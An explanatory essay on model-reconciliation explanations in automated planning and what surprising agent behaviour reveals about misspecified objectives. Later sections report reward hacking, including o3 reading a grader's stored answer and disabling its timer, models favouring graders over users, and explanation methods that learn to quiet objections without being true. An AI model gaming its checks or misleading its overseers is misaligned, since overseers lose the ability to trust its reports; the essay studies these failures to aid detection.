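# Explaining surprising AI behaviour by model reconciliation, and what it reveals about a misspecified objective

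## Surprising behaviour and the idea of reconciling models

Model reconciliation is a way of explaining an artificial agent's behaviour to someone who expected it to do something else. It comes from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs that work out a course of action before carrying it out. The method assumes that the person has a mental model of what the agent can do, what its actions cost and what it is trying to achieve, and that the surprise comes from errors in this model. The explanation corrects the model, usually with the smallest change that makes the behaviour look sensible. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, and *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still treats it as a recurring theme of the field.

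The method also bears on a problem in AI safety. People sometimes give an agent instructions that do not capture what they wanted, and the agent follows them. If its behaviour then surprises people, and the explanation lies in what the agent is pursuing rather than in its body or surroundings, they have a clue to their mistake. How useful the clue is depends on how the method works, and its inventors did not build it for this purpose.

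### A robot that tucks its arm

The 2017 paper's example is Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm and a torso that it can raise and lower. Its task is to carry a block from one location to another. The robot picks up the block, tucks in its arm, drives across and puts the block down. An observer sees no reason for it to tuck in its arm. As far as they know, the robot can drive off from wherever it is standing, so it should only need to pick up the block, move and put the block down.

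Fetch can topple over if it drives with its arm out and its torso raised. The robot's description of "move" therefore requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso, while the observer's description has neither condition. The robot's description of "tuck" also includes lowering the torso, which the observer does not know. The explanation that Chakraborti and colleagues give includes one of these three differences, that moving requires a tucked arm.

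That is enough. Once the observer accepts this fact, the three-step plan no longer works even in their own picture of the robot, the four-step plan is the shortest one left, and the surprise is gone. They never hear about the torso, and for this plan they do not need to. (If they find out half of the story about the torso later, the plan can become puzzling again, which is one reason why several kinds of explanation exist.)

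### Plans, policies and what makes them best

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a book on this line of research, describes a planning problem in terms of states and actions. A state is a list of the facts that hold at some moment, such as that the block is at location one and the arm is tucked. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. Each action also has a cost, which is a positive number. The problem also includes a starting state and a goal. The goal specifies only the facts that must hold at the end, so other facts may turn out in ways that whoever wrote the goal would have minded.

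A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state where the goal holds. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and it is optimal if no plan costs less. If every action costs 1, Fetch's plan costs 4, which is optimal in the robot's description of the world.

A fixed sequence of actions is not much use when actions have uncertain results, so researchers use a Markov decision process instead. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a transition function, a reward function, and a discount factor. The transition function gives the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and the discount factor, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The solution is a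 policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. A policy is optimal if it yields the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, and more than one policy can be optimal.

The agent's objective is its goal or reward function. The rest of the model is the domain, which consists of the states, the actions and their effects, and the starting state. Costs can belong to either part, because a cost can record a fact, such as how long a corridor takes to cross, or a preference, such as how much somebody minds the noise. You can't tell which it records from the number alone.

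### Two models of one agent

The overseer is the person who sets the agent's task and judges its behaviour; the planning papers mostly use "human" or "user". Explaining a surprise to the overseer involves two models. The agent's model is the domain and objective it plans with. The human's model of the agent is what the overseer believes the agent's model to be. It is easy to confuse with the overseer's knowledge of their own abilities, which Sreedharan and colleagues give a separate symbol. They also point out that the human's model of the agent represents what the overseer expects, so it may contain plans that the agent could never carry out.

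On this view, surprise depends on the observer's model of the agent and is a poor guide to the quality of the agent's behaviour. The book's example is a toddler who makes an optimal chess move. The move is baffling because it does not fit what people believe about toddlers, even though nobody thinks it is a mistake.

The formal problem can now be put in two lines. Write A for the agent's model and H for the human's model of the agent. Let cost(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, counted as infinite if the plan fails there, and let best(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in M. An explanation is needed when

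cost(π, A) = best(A), but cost(π, H) > best(H).

The plan is optimal in the agent's model, but the overseer believes a better one was available. For Fetch, the left-hand side is 4 = 4 and the right-hand side is 4 > 3.

An explanation is a set of edits to H, each a single change such as adding a precondition, correcting a cost or removing a goal. Together the edits must produce a new model H′ in which the gap between cost(π, H′) and best(H′) is smaller than the corresponding gap in H. The explanation is complete if the new gap is zero. In Fetch's case, one edit reduces the gap from 1 to 0.

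Chakraborti and colleagues require an explanation to show that the plan is optimal, not just that it works, because psychological research finds that people typically ask why this happened and not something else. Showing that a plan works doesn't explain why the AI chose it over another. If the plan is optimal in the overseer's corrected model, then in that model it is at least as good as any alternative the overseer could come up with.

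The argument works only if the overseer can find those alternatives and compare them, and the 2017 paper assumes that the human plans as well as the machine. This is plainly false of most people and most planners. A person can have an entirely correct model of an agent and still fail to see why its plan is best. A later survey, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020), treats limited reasoning as a separate source of puzzlement with its own remedies, such as simplified versions of the problem.

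### What was new in 2017

Planning researchers had already worked on explanation for decades. One well-known approach, as the 2020 survey describes it, explains why an action is in the plan by tracing a chain of causes from that action to the goal. The action makes some fact true, a later action needs that fact, and so on. Every link comes from the planner's own model. The 2017 paper calls this a "soliloquy", and grants that it may suit an expert who is debugging the system and knows how it works. For anyone else, the chain may repeat what they already know without addressing what they misunderstand.

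A soliloquy would work fairly well for Fetch, because the chain from "tuck" to "move" includes the fact the observer lacks. It works less well when the false belief concerns something the agent did not do. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that searches a damaged building while a commander outside follows along on an old map. The robot takes a different route from the one the commander expects. The commander wrongly believes that fire blocks a passage on the robot's route and that a passage on their own preferred route is clear. The reconciling explanation corrects both beliefs, whereas a causal account of the robot's plan would correct only the first. It would have no reason to mention the second passage, because the robot never goes there, and the commander would go on believing that their own route was open.

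Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, draw the same contrast in logic. They call an explanation monolithic if it ignores the listener, and define it as a minimal set of the agent's own statements that entails what is being explained. Suppose the agent's knowledge contains *a*, "if *a* then *b*" and "if *a* then *c*", and the person's contains "not *a*" and "if *a* then *b*". The monolithic explanation of *b* consists of *a* and "if *a* then *b*". The reconciling explanation adds *a* to the person's knowledge and removes "not *a*", which conflicts with it. It omits the rule because the person already has it.

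This assumes the agent has some access to H. The original paper takes the human's model as given, in the same format as the robot's, but notes that in practice someone would have to learn it.

### Changing the behaviour or changing the belief

An agent can deal with a gap between A and H either by explaining its behaviour or by avoiding the surprise and doing what the overseer expects. Researchers call the second approach explicable behaviour, and it is the older of the two ideas.

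Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, motivate it with a robot that has to darken a room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the light bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving about, which the people in the room may not realise, breaking the bulbs could well be the cheapest plan. To steer it away from such plans, Zhang and colleagues have the agent minimise

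cost of the plan + α × distance from the plan the human expects,

where the number α sets how much the expectation counts. The expected plan is hidden in somebody's head, so they estimate the distance from examples. People watch a plan unfold and label each action with the task it seems to serve. An action for which they can find no task, such as a rover driving back to the square it has just left, counts as inexplicable, and in their evaluation the share of actions with a label is the plan's explicability score. A program trained on these labels then scores new plans.

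*Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) extends the idea to Markov decision processes and to agents that learn by trial and error. In its example, a drone flies in a heavy wind that the observer does not know about. The best path is a wide curve. A zigzag that stays closer to the expected straight line requires more sharp turns but looks more normal from the ground. The agent maximises its expected reward plus a weighted score for how closely its likely paths match those the observer would predict. The observer's reward function and beliefs about the wind may both differ from the agent's, although the paper assumes that they agree on the goal.

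Explicable behaviour has a price, since the agent gives up some quality to look normal, and sometimes the expected plan is impossible for it. Explanation lets the agent keep its best plan but takes up communication and the overseer's attention. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, put the two on one scale. Their algorithm, MEGA, looks for a plan π and a set of edits E such that the agent can execute π, π is optimal in the overseer's model after the edits, and the following sum is as small as possible:

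number of edits in E + α × (cost(π, A) − best(A)).

For example, with α at 0.5, a plan that costs 3 more than the optimum but needs no explanation scores 1.5. The optimal plan with two edits scores 2, so the agent picks the first plan and explains nothing. With α at 1, the scores are 3 and 2, so the agent picks the optimal plan and explains it. Once α is at least as large as the total number of differences between the two models, the method always returns one of the agent's optimal plans, choosing whichever needs the shortest explanation. A low α would suit a rover on Mars or a robot in a collapsed building, where bandwidth is limited. Another of the paper's examples is a robot that can perform complex new manoeuvres after a software update. It could reveal only some of the changes and otherwise behave as before, to avoid alarming the person who works with it.

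The rescue robot from *Expectation-Aware Planning* has a similar choice. It can take its optimal route and report the two facts about the passages, or clear some rubble and use a corridor that it and its overseer already know about. Clearing rubble takes extra work, and the resulting plan is optimal in neither model, but it works in both without any corrections. Sreedharan and colleagues accept either option, because they require only that the plan be valid in the agent's model and in the overseer's corrected one. They also treat explanations as actions in the plan, so the agent decides when to explain in the same way it decides when to move. An ordinary action can then serve as an explanation, as when someone demonstrates a skill instead of describing it. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that finding a valid solution of this kind is in the same complexity class as ordinary planning.

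Explicable behaviour has a benefit and a drawback for an overseer who suspects a wrong objective. A robot that closes the blinds because people expect it to leaves the bulbs intact, but its goal is still only "dark room". Because nothing looks odd, the behaviour gives the overseer no reason to examine that goal.

### The agent's model as the standard

Both responses leave the agent's objective unchanged. A third response would be to change that objective, but the original problem statement does not include this option. The closest the 2017 paper comes is a passing remark that the human might use an explanation to negotiate, for example to update the robot's model.

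The omission comes from a restriction on the direction of edits, not from the notation. The models include goals, so "the agent has this goal" and "the agent lacks that goal" are edits like any other. These are objective edits, and an explanation can use them to correct an overseer's mistaken belief about what the agent is optimising. But Chakraborti and colleagues allow only edits that agree with the planner's model, so every correction moves H towards A. They impose this restriction partly to keep the agent honest, since a planner could otherwise give explanations that are false according to its own model.

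Later work acknowledges that the framework treats the agent's model as the ground truth. Vasileiou and colleagues list this first among its implicit assumptions, and defend it on the grounds that the explanation is given from the agent's perspective, from which its own model is bound to look correct. Zhang and Zakershahrak (2019), in *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming*, add that a robot that knew its model was wrong should already have updated it. They describe an explanation as a request for changes to the human's model, and note that it may become an "error report" if the robot's model proves to be the faulty one. They do not discuss what should happen after the report.

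Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, observe that earlier methods could explain a robot's mistaken belief but gave the user no way to correct it. Their system, which uses a wheelchair-mounted robotic arm for people with severe motor impairments, allows both. The user can ask why the robot cannot open a drawer, learn that the robot has recorded the drawer as already open, and answer that it is closed. The system then overwrites the robot's record. Reconciliation therefore runs both ways, but only for facts about the scene in front of the robot. Teaching it a new skill or a new kind of object still takes an expert, and the user cannot dispute its objective.

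Anyone can settle a disagreement about a drawer by looking at it, but looking does not help in the same way when the two sides disagree about an objective. If the overseer thinks the agent has a certain goal and the agent's model shows otherwise, the overseer is wrong about what the agent is pursuing. Whether the agent should be pursuing it is a separate question, which depends on the intended outcome, meaning what the overseer wanted to happen, whether or not they ever put it into words. The intended outcome may appear in neither A nor H, and the 2017 problem statement has no symbol for it.

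In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) describe their aim as inverting the process of explanation. They treat a user's stated goal as incomplete evidence, shaped by what the user believed about the robot, and try to infer from it what the user wanted. For example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The easiest plan uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard, but the user wanted good tea and did not think to say so. Mechergui and Sreedharan distinguish achieving what the user wanted from explicable behaviour. The robot need not make the tea the way the user imagined, which might involve a ladder it cannot climb, as long as the result is right. Their 2024 paper extends the approach to reward functions, which they regard as a means to an outcome and therefore open to error.

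The robot in the bright room shows how much the two questions can differ. Suppose its overseer believes that it moves about easily and that its objective includes a heavy penalty for breaking things. The overseer expects it to close the blinds, but it breaks the bulbs instead. Two edits to the overseer's model explain this. The robot can barely move, and its objective contains no penalty for breakage. Once the overseer accepts both edits, breaking the bulbs is the optimal plan in the corrected model. The explanation is complete and true, so the problem as posed in 2017 is solved. The overseer can only accept that the robot barely moves, but the missing penalty is a fact about the instructions somebody gave it, and the sensible reaction is to change them.

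## What a surprise can and cannot tell the overseer

The robot broke the light bulbs partly because of a physical limitation and partly because of a gap in the objective. An overseer who has just seen something odd doesn't know which kind of reason explains it, and has to rule out several others before blaming the objective.

### A delivery robot with two routes

In this constructed example, a hospital robot carries supplies from the pharmacy to the operating theatres, either through a ward or around it by a service loop. The overseer believes that the ward route has a cost of 4, that the robot's objective adds a penalty of 8 for disturbing patients, and that the loop has a cost of 10. They therefore expect the robot to take the loop, but it goes through the ward.

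The overseer is wrong about three things. In fact, a detour makes the ward route cost 7, a slow lift makes the loop cost 14, and the robot's objective has no penalty for disturbing patients.

| | Ward route | Service loop | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the overseer believes | 4 + 8 = 12 | 10 | Loop |
| What the robot plans with | 7 | 14 | Ward |
| True costs, with the charge included | 7 + 8 = 15 | 14 | Loop |

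The robot chose well by its own objective. But with the true route costs and the penalty the overseer thought was in force, the loop is still better than the ward route, by only 1. The overseer had the costs of both routes wrong but was still right to expect the loop, given the objective they had in mind. The robot went through the ward because its actual objective is different.

### Six causes of a surprise

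Sreedharan (2023), in *Human-Aware AI*, attributes mismatches between people's expectations and a system's behaviour to three asymmetries. The two sides may differ in their knowledge, their ability to reason from it, or their vocabulary. This division is too coarse for an overseer who suspects a wrong objective, because it counts both a slow lift and a missing charge as differences in knowledge. A finer division gives six causes.

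| Asymmetry | Cause | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The overseer is wrong about the world or the agent's abilities | The behaviour looks right once they know the facts | Check the facts, then work out the best plan again under the objective they believe in |
| Knowledge | The agent's objective is not what the overseer thinks it is | The behaviour still looks wrong once they know all the facts | Inspect the objective, or vary the costs and see when the agent's choice changes |
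| Knowledge | Both agree on the reward, but the overseer wrote it with a wrong picture of the domain | The behaviour is optimal for the agreed reward, and the overseer still doesn't want it | Ask what outcome they wanted, not what reward they wrote |
| Inference | The agent planned badly | A better plan exists in the agent's own model | Compute that plan, repeat the task, or allow more planning time |
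| Inference | The overseer could not work out the consequences | They describe the agent's model correctly but predict the wrong plan | Show them the alternatives and their costs |
| Vocabulary | The two use different concepts | They agree on a rule but apply it to different situations | Have both label the same situations |

Some of these are hard to tell apart even when every number is known. Suppose the charge is in the robot's objective after all, and the lift is so slow that the loop costs 16. The ward route costs 15 with the charge, so the robot takes it. If the charge of 8 measures how much the overseer minds disturbing patients, the robot did the right thing and the overseer only needed to hear about the costs. But if they wanted no disturbance at all, and picked 8 because by their own figures anything above 6 would keep the robot out of the ward, the reward is misspecified. The two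 models are the same in both cases, and only the intended outcome differs.

Mechergui and Sreedharan base their definition of misspecification on this point. The overseer chooses a reward that produces what they want in the domain as they understand it. The reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for it in the agent's domain violates the overseer's expectations. The overseer can't always fix this by writing a better reward, since an overseer who has confused two switches may reject every reward that would work.

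A difference in vocabulary can produce the same behaviour as a missing penalty. The robot's objective might penalise disturbing patients but count a patient as disturbed only when somebody speaks to the robot, while the overseer means anyone its wheels wake. The penalty then never applies on a night when nobody speaks to the robot, yet an overseer who reads the objective will find it where they expected it. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021) calls the repairs "vocabulary reconciliation". They include adding concepts to the system, teaching new ones to the person, and correcting concepts that the two apply differently.

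Two routes are easy to compare, so the overseer's own reasoning is unlikely to be the cause of the surprise. It becomes a likely cause if the robot has to put twenty deliveries in order. Sreedharan and colleagues note that work on model reconciliation has mostly dealt with gaps in knowledge instead.

### Wrong objective or bad planning

An overseer who sees only behaviour will find it hardest to tell a wrong objective from bad planning. One simple check is whether the agent could have done what the overseer wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) counts a failure as pursuit of the wrong goal only if the agent can achieve the intended one in the same situation. If the delivery robot can't operate the lift, the overseer can infer little about its objective from its trip through the ward.

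Another check is to improve the agent and see what happens. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how its actions change the world. A better model should make the agent more competent, but if its reward is wrong, this could make matters worse, because the agent would plan more effectively towards the wrong goal.

Repeating the task also helps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts:

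error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, as a wrong objective would produce, and variance is the part that changes. The study sampled at least 30 answers to each question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. Variance made up a larger share of the models' errors the longer they reasoned or acted. Larger models in one family were more consistent on easy questions, but not on the hardest. Newer models may behave differently from these 2025 ones, but the result is a reason not to infer an objective from a single odd act at the end of a long task.

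Consistent behaviour proves less than inconsistent behaviour, because a planner that always stops at the first route it finds could send the robot through the ward every time, whatever the objective.

The most informative test is to change the circumstances. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a machine that tries to learn a person's reward function by watching them. Watching the person do one task is never enough, because infinitely many reward functions would lead to the same behaviour. If the machine can choose the tasks, it can find the reward function by binary search, and the number of tasks it needs grows only logarithmically with the required precision.

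An overseer could do the same to the robot. With the loop's cost fixed at 14, they gradually raise the cost of the ward route, for instance by closing doors, until the robot switches to the loop. A robot with a charge of 8 switches once the ward route costs more than 6, and a robot with no charge switches once it costs more than 14. The size of the charge is 14 minus the ward route's cost at the switching point. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two environments are typically enough to determine a reward up to a constant, for agents whose choices contain a known kind of randomness.

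All of this assumes that the overseer knows how the agent gets from an objective to an action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They write behaviour as π = p(R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns rewards into policies, and show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The trip through the ward fits a robot whose reward function penalises costs and whose planner maximises reward. It equally fits a robot whose reward function favours costs and whose planner minimises reward, or one that goes through the ward regardless of its objective. Watching the robot in more environments doesn't resolve this, and neither does preferring the simplest explanation, since some of the absurd ones are among the simplest.

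Armstrong and Mindermann were considering human behaviour, and the overseer of a planning program is in a better position. Someone wrote the planner, so the overseer can run it on the agent's model and confirm that the ward route is the best plan under that model. A trained neural network, however, usually has no separate planner to run.

Researchers can test a network by setting possible objectives against each other. OpenAI gives the example of training a language model to believe that the program grading its code rewards a certain style. If the model adopts the style, it may be seeking the grader's reward, but it may also have inferred that the user likes the style, or the training may have just made the style more salient. The researchers therefore make the model choose between what the grader rewards and what the user or developer wants. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026)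 reports that OpenAI's o3 strongly favoured the grader in this work, and increasingly so as its training went on.

### False alarms and missed cases

A surprise can be a false alarm. The robot with the charge in place and a loop that costs 16 does what its overseer would have wanted if they had known about the lift, but an observer in the corridor can't tell it from the robot with no charge. It is also easy to mistake an actor's false beliefs for strange goals. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) observes that behaviour that looks poor may be nearly optimal under the actor's mistaken beliefs about how things work. In simulations and a study with 12 participants, estimating these beliefs first gave a more accurate picture of what people intended.

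Missed cases are more worrying, because nothing prompts the overseer to investigate. Suppose building work raises the cost of the ward route to 16. The robot with no charge now takes the loop at 14, as its overseer expects, and will keep doing so until the work ends. Training can produce the same coincidence. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained to collect coins in a video game, whose behaviour looked right during training. Under changed conditions it could still get through the levels but no longer pursued the coins.

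Amin and colleagues also consider an agent that faces whatever tasks come along and learns from a demonstration each time it surprises the person. They prove that the number of surprises is at most of the order of d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of unknown quantities in the reward and ε is the loss the person will tolerate. But the bound covers only errors the person notices. Amin and colleagues say that an unnoticed error should arguably not count as a mistake. That is reasonable if the aim is to satisfy the person, but an overseer who wants to find out whether the objective is wrong needs to count unnoticed errors too.

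Some signs of a wrong reward are too small to surprise anyone on their own. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. One goblin in an answer could be charming, and the pattern became clear only when OpenAI counted. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. A reward meant to encourage that personality had been giving higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures, and the habit spread to answers without the personality.

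### Abrupt shifts in capable agents

In an early study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) showed how long a wrong reward can go unnoticed. They trained agents in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each slightly different from the "true" reward, which represented what the designer wanted. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured the right quantity in too small an area. The researchers then made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents did worse on the true reward, and with four of those five their behaviour changed abruptly.

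In one traffic task, the true reward favoured short commutes and the proxy favoured a high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway kept their speed, so the average rose, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck. An overseer who had watched only the smaller networks would have seen sensible merging and had no reason to doubt the proxy, which was the same for all the networks.

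Pan and colleagues proposed anomaly detection as a response. Their benchmark, Polynomaly, provides a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and tests whether a detector can flag other policies that do badly on the true reward. The detectors they tried compare the actions that the two policies would take in the same situations. One detector ranked a bad COVID policy as more anomalous than an acceptable one 88.1% of the time, but the figure was only 57.1% on one of the traffic tasks, where guessing would give 50%. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, so these figures are rough. The method automates surprise by using the trusted policy in place of the overseer's expectations, and an unusually good policy may also trigger it.

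Later evidence supports only part of the 2022 findings. According to Rogero, more capable models exploit flaws in their rewards in more sophisticated ways, but studies have had conflicting results on whether they do so more often. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

### Would anyone have noticed?

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes a clear case in OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring system timed the program and checked its output against a known correct answer. o3's program searched the running scoring system for that answer, which was already there, and returned it. It also switched off the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish. The output was correct and seemed to take almost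 no time.

Someone who checked only whether the output was correct would have seen a success. METR noticed the cheating because this task belonged to RE-Bench, a set of tasks where some scores were impossibly high. In METR's other set, HCAST, no score can exceed 1, so a successful cheat's score looks the same as an honest solution's. METR therefore had another AI model read the HCAST transcripts, and people reviewed the runs it flagged and found cheating in 0.7% of all runs in that set. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

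Looking for high scores missed a good deal of cheating even on RE-Bench. When METR's staff read every run in the suspicious groups of tasks, they found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so produced unremarkable scores. On runs of an older model, the two methods together found five cheats. Looking for high scores found three of them, and the AI reader found four.

Misunderstanding the task does not explain o3's behaviour well. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics-chip task fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. METR points out that its tests give the model no reward, and takes the cheating as evidence of what training had rewarded.

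A headline result can now depend on whether anyone checks for cheating. METR (2026) tried to measure how long humans take on software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Easy tasks may not reveal the problem, since *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every coding model it tested tried to obtain answers instead of working them out, mostly on the hardest problems. METR finds the openness of Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

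## Estimating what the overseer believes about the agent

An agent needs some idea of what its overseer believes about it before it can correct those beliefs. The original method avoids this problem by assuming that the agent already has the human's whole model, written in the agent's planning language, PDDL, and that the human plans as well as the agent does. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed access to the model and a shared format so that they could concentrate on generating explanations. They needed to assume equal planning ability because a plan that is optimal in the corrected model will satisfy a person only if that person can see that it is optimal.

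None of the three holds in practice. In *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) remark that there is "no PDDL inside the human's head". The agent has only an estimate of the human's model, and Vasileiou and colleagues still assumed in 2024 that it has at least that. The agent computes its explanation from this estimate, but the explanation has to work for a person whose actual model may differ from it.

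### When the agent is unsure what the overseer believes

Watching people work is a common way to find out what they believe, but it is of limited use for finding out what they believe about a robot. Sreedharan and colleagues note that a person's behaviour reveals how they see their own task and abilities, not how they see the robot's. For example, a porter who always walks through the ward may still think that robots belong in the service loop.

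The agent may be able to narrow the possibilities down to a list, though. This is the case that Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) deal with in *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*. Their agent divides the conditions in the human's model into known ones and possible ones, and gives each possible condition a probability. With k possible conditions there are 2^k possible models. The probability of a model is the product of p for every possible condition it contains and 1 − p for every one it lacks. The agent then looks for a single explanation that works whichever model is the real one. Its measure of success is

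robustness of E = total probability of the models in which the plan is optimal after the edits in E.

An explanation with a robustness of 1 is "conformant".

In the constructed example of the hospital robot that went through the ward, the robot knows that its overseer assigns the service loop a cost of 10. It estimates a 0.7 chance that the overseer believes there is a penalty of 8 for disturbing patients, and a 0.5 chance that the overseer has heard about the detour, which raises the cost of the ward route from 4 to 7. The formal definition covers preconditions, effects, starting facts and goals, but the arithmetic is the same for costs. The table compares the costs of the ward route and the loop as the overseer would see them after each explanation.

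| What the overseer believes | Probability | No explanation | "The lift is slow" | "There is no charge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, no detour | 0.35 | 12 against 10 | 12 against 14 | 4 against 10 |
| Charge and detour | 0.35 | 15 against 10 | 15 against 14 | 7 against 10 |
| No charge, no detour | 0.15 | 4 against 10 | 4 against 14 | 4 against 10 |
| Detour, no charge | 0.15 | 7 against 10 | 7 against 14 | 7 against 10 |
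| Robustness | | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1 |

If the robot were certain that the overseer believed in the charge and had not heard about the detour, either statement would work. Because the robot is uncertain, only the objective edit is safe. This result depends on the numbers. If the lift were slow enough to make the loop cost 20, the statement about the lift would also work in every row.

Checking every possible model takes a long time because each check means solving a planning problem. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore check only two. The most permissive model has every possible helpful effect and starting fact, no possible precondition or harmful effect, and the smallest possible goal. The strictest model is the opposite. If the plan is optimal in the permissive model and works in the strict one, it is optimal in all the possible models. This is because any rival plan that works in one of them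 also works in the permissive model at the same cost, so a lower-cost rival would show up there. With 16 possible models, the shortcut reduced the running time from 936 seconds to 292.

In their own example with 16 models, a rescue robot's commander may be wrong about four things: whether each of two passages is open, whether the robot can use its hands, and whether it needs its hands to clear rubble. The conformant explanation is that the robot cannot use its hands, that it would need them to clear rubble, and that one of the passages is blocked, although the commander already knew the second of these.

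Sreedharan and colleagues warn that redundant statements like this can annoy people and reduce their trust. They are also common. In the 30 test problems of the 2021 article, 51 of the 112 corrections in conformant explanations concerned conditions the agent was unsure about, so the listener may have known them already.

The agent can ask first instead. A conditional explanation is a plan for a conversation in which the agent either asks a question or makes a correction, depending on the answers so far. The rescue robot might ask whether the commander knows that a passage has collapsed. If the commander does, the robot may have nothing left to explain. On the same 30 problems, this approach reduced the number of corrections to 89 but added 49 questions, so the conversations were longer overall. A quicker variant guesses at the uncertain conditions, finds an explanation, and then asks the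 person whether the guesses were right. It found its first explanation in under 30 seconds on every problem, while the other two methods sometimes took almost half an hour.

The technique also works for a team of overseers. The agent merges their models, treating a condition as known if it appears in all of them and as possible if it appears in only some. It can then give everyone the same explanation, though this means telling some people things they did not need to hear.

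The user studies in the 2021 article left out all of these explanations, on the grounds that they differ from ordinary ones only in how the agent estimates the human's model. Leaving them out is reasonable if the question is whether people can follow a correction. But ordinary explanations don't contain redundant statements or preliminary questions, so the studies could not show how people react to either.

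### When the overseer does not think in the agent's terms

Even a list of possible models contains only planning models. Real overseers may think in less detail than the agent, or in different concepts, and then the list may not contain a model that fits.

One remedy is to assume a simple stand-in for the human's model. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest the agent's own model with some facts left out. In the extreme case, the stand-in is empty and represents someone who thinks any plan would work. When the person asks why the agent didn't do something else, the agent adds back just enough facts to show that the alternative would fail. This works even if the person has false beliefs about those facts rather than being unaware of them, although they may then also doubt the agent's plan and need to ask about its steps. The approach suits alternatives that are impossible, but the delivery robot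 could have taken the loop, so no missing fact will show its overseer that the loop would have failed.

Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) go further in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* and do without any description of the person's beliefs. They start with a list of messages about the agent's model, each with a cost. People read a random selection of the messages, watch the agent act, and mark each step as explicable or not. A program learns from these marks to predict whether people who have read certain messages will accept a certain step. To explain new behaviour, the agent chooses the set of messages m that minimises

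cost of m + α × number of steps that people would still find inexplicable after reading m.

The number α sets how much a puzzling step matters compared with the effort of communicating. The people who did the marking stand in for the human's model, which does not appear in this formula.

The paper's example is a warehouse robot that sometimes detours to a station where it recharges and where it must take fragile boxes for inspection. Describing what the station does may not help, because an employee who hears that the robot recharges there will still be puzzled if they think its battery is full.

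Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method with 45 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The robot had a full battery and was carrying a fragile box. Participants learned some basic rules, passed a short test on them and watched eight runs, receiving another message after each. The researchers dropped seven people who saw nothing odd in the first run. A simple decision tree trained on data from the other 38 predicted people's marks with a cross-validation score of 0.935. It also allowed a shorter explanation than the usual one, which states both that the box is fragile and that fragile boxes need inspection. The tree predicted that the inspection rule would be enough, because people who heard it could work out that the box must be fragile.

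The score is high partly because the researchers gave everyone the same instructions to make their mental models similar. A mixed group would be harder to predict. For such a group, the paper suggests sorting users into types and learning a separate function for each. The method assumes that people judge each step by the current situation alone and that the order of the messages does not matter.

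A deeper problem for an overseer who suspects a wrong objective is that the program learns what stops people from objecting. The delivery robot's overseer would accept the trip through the ward after hearing about the slow lift, so a program trained on such reactions could learn to mention the lift every time and never the missing charge. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not even require the messages to be true.

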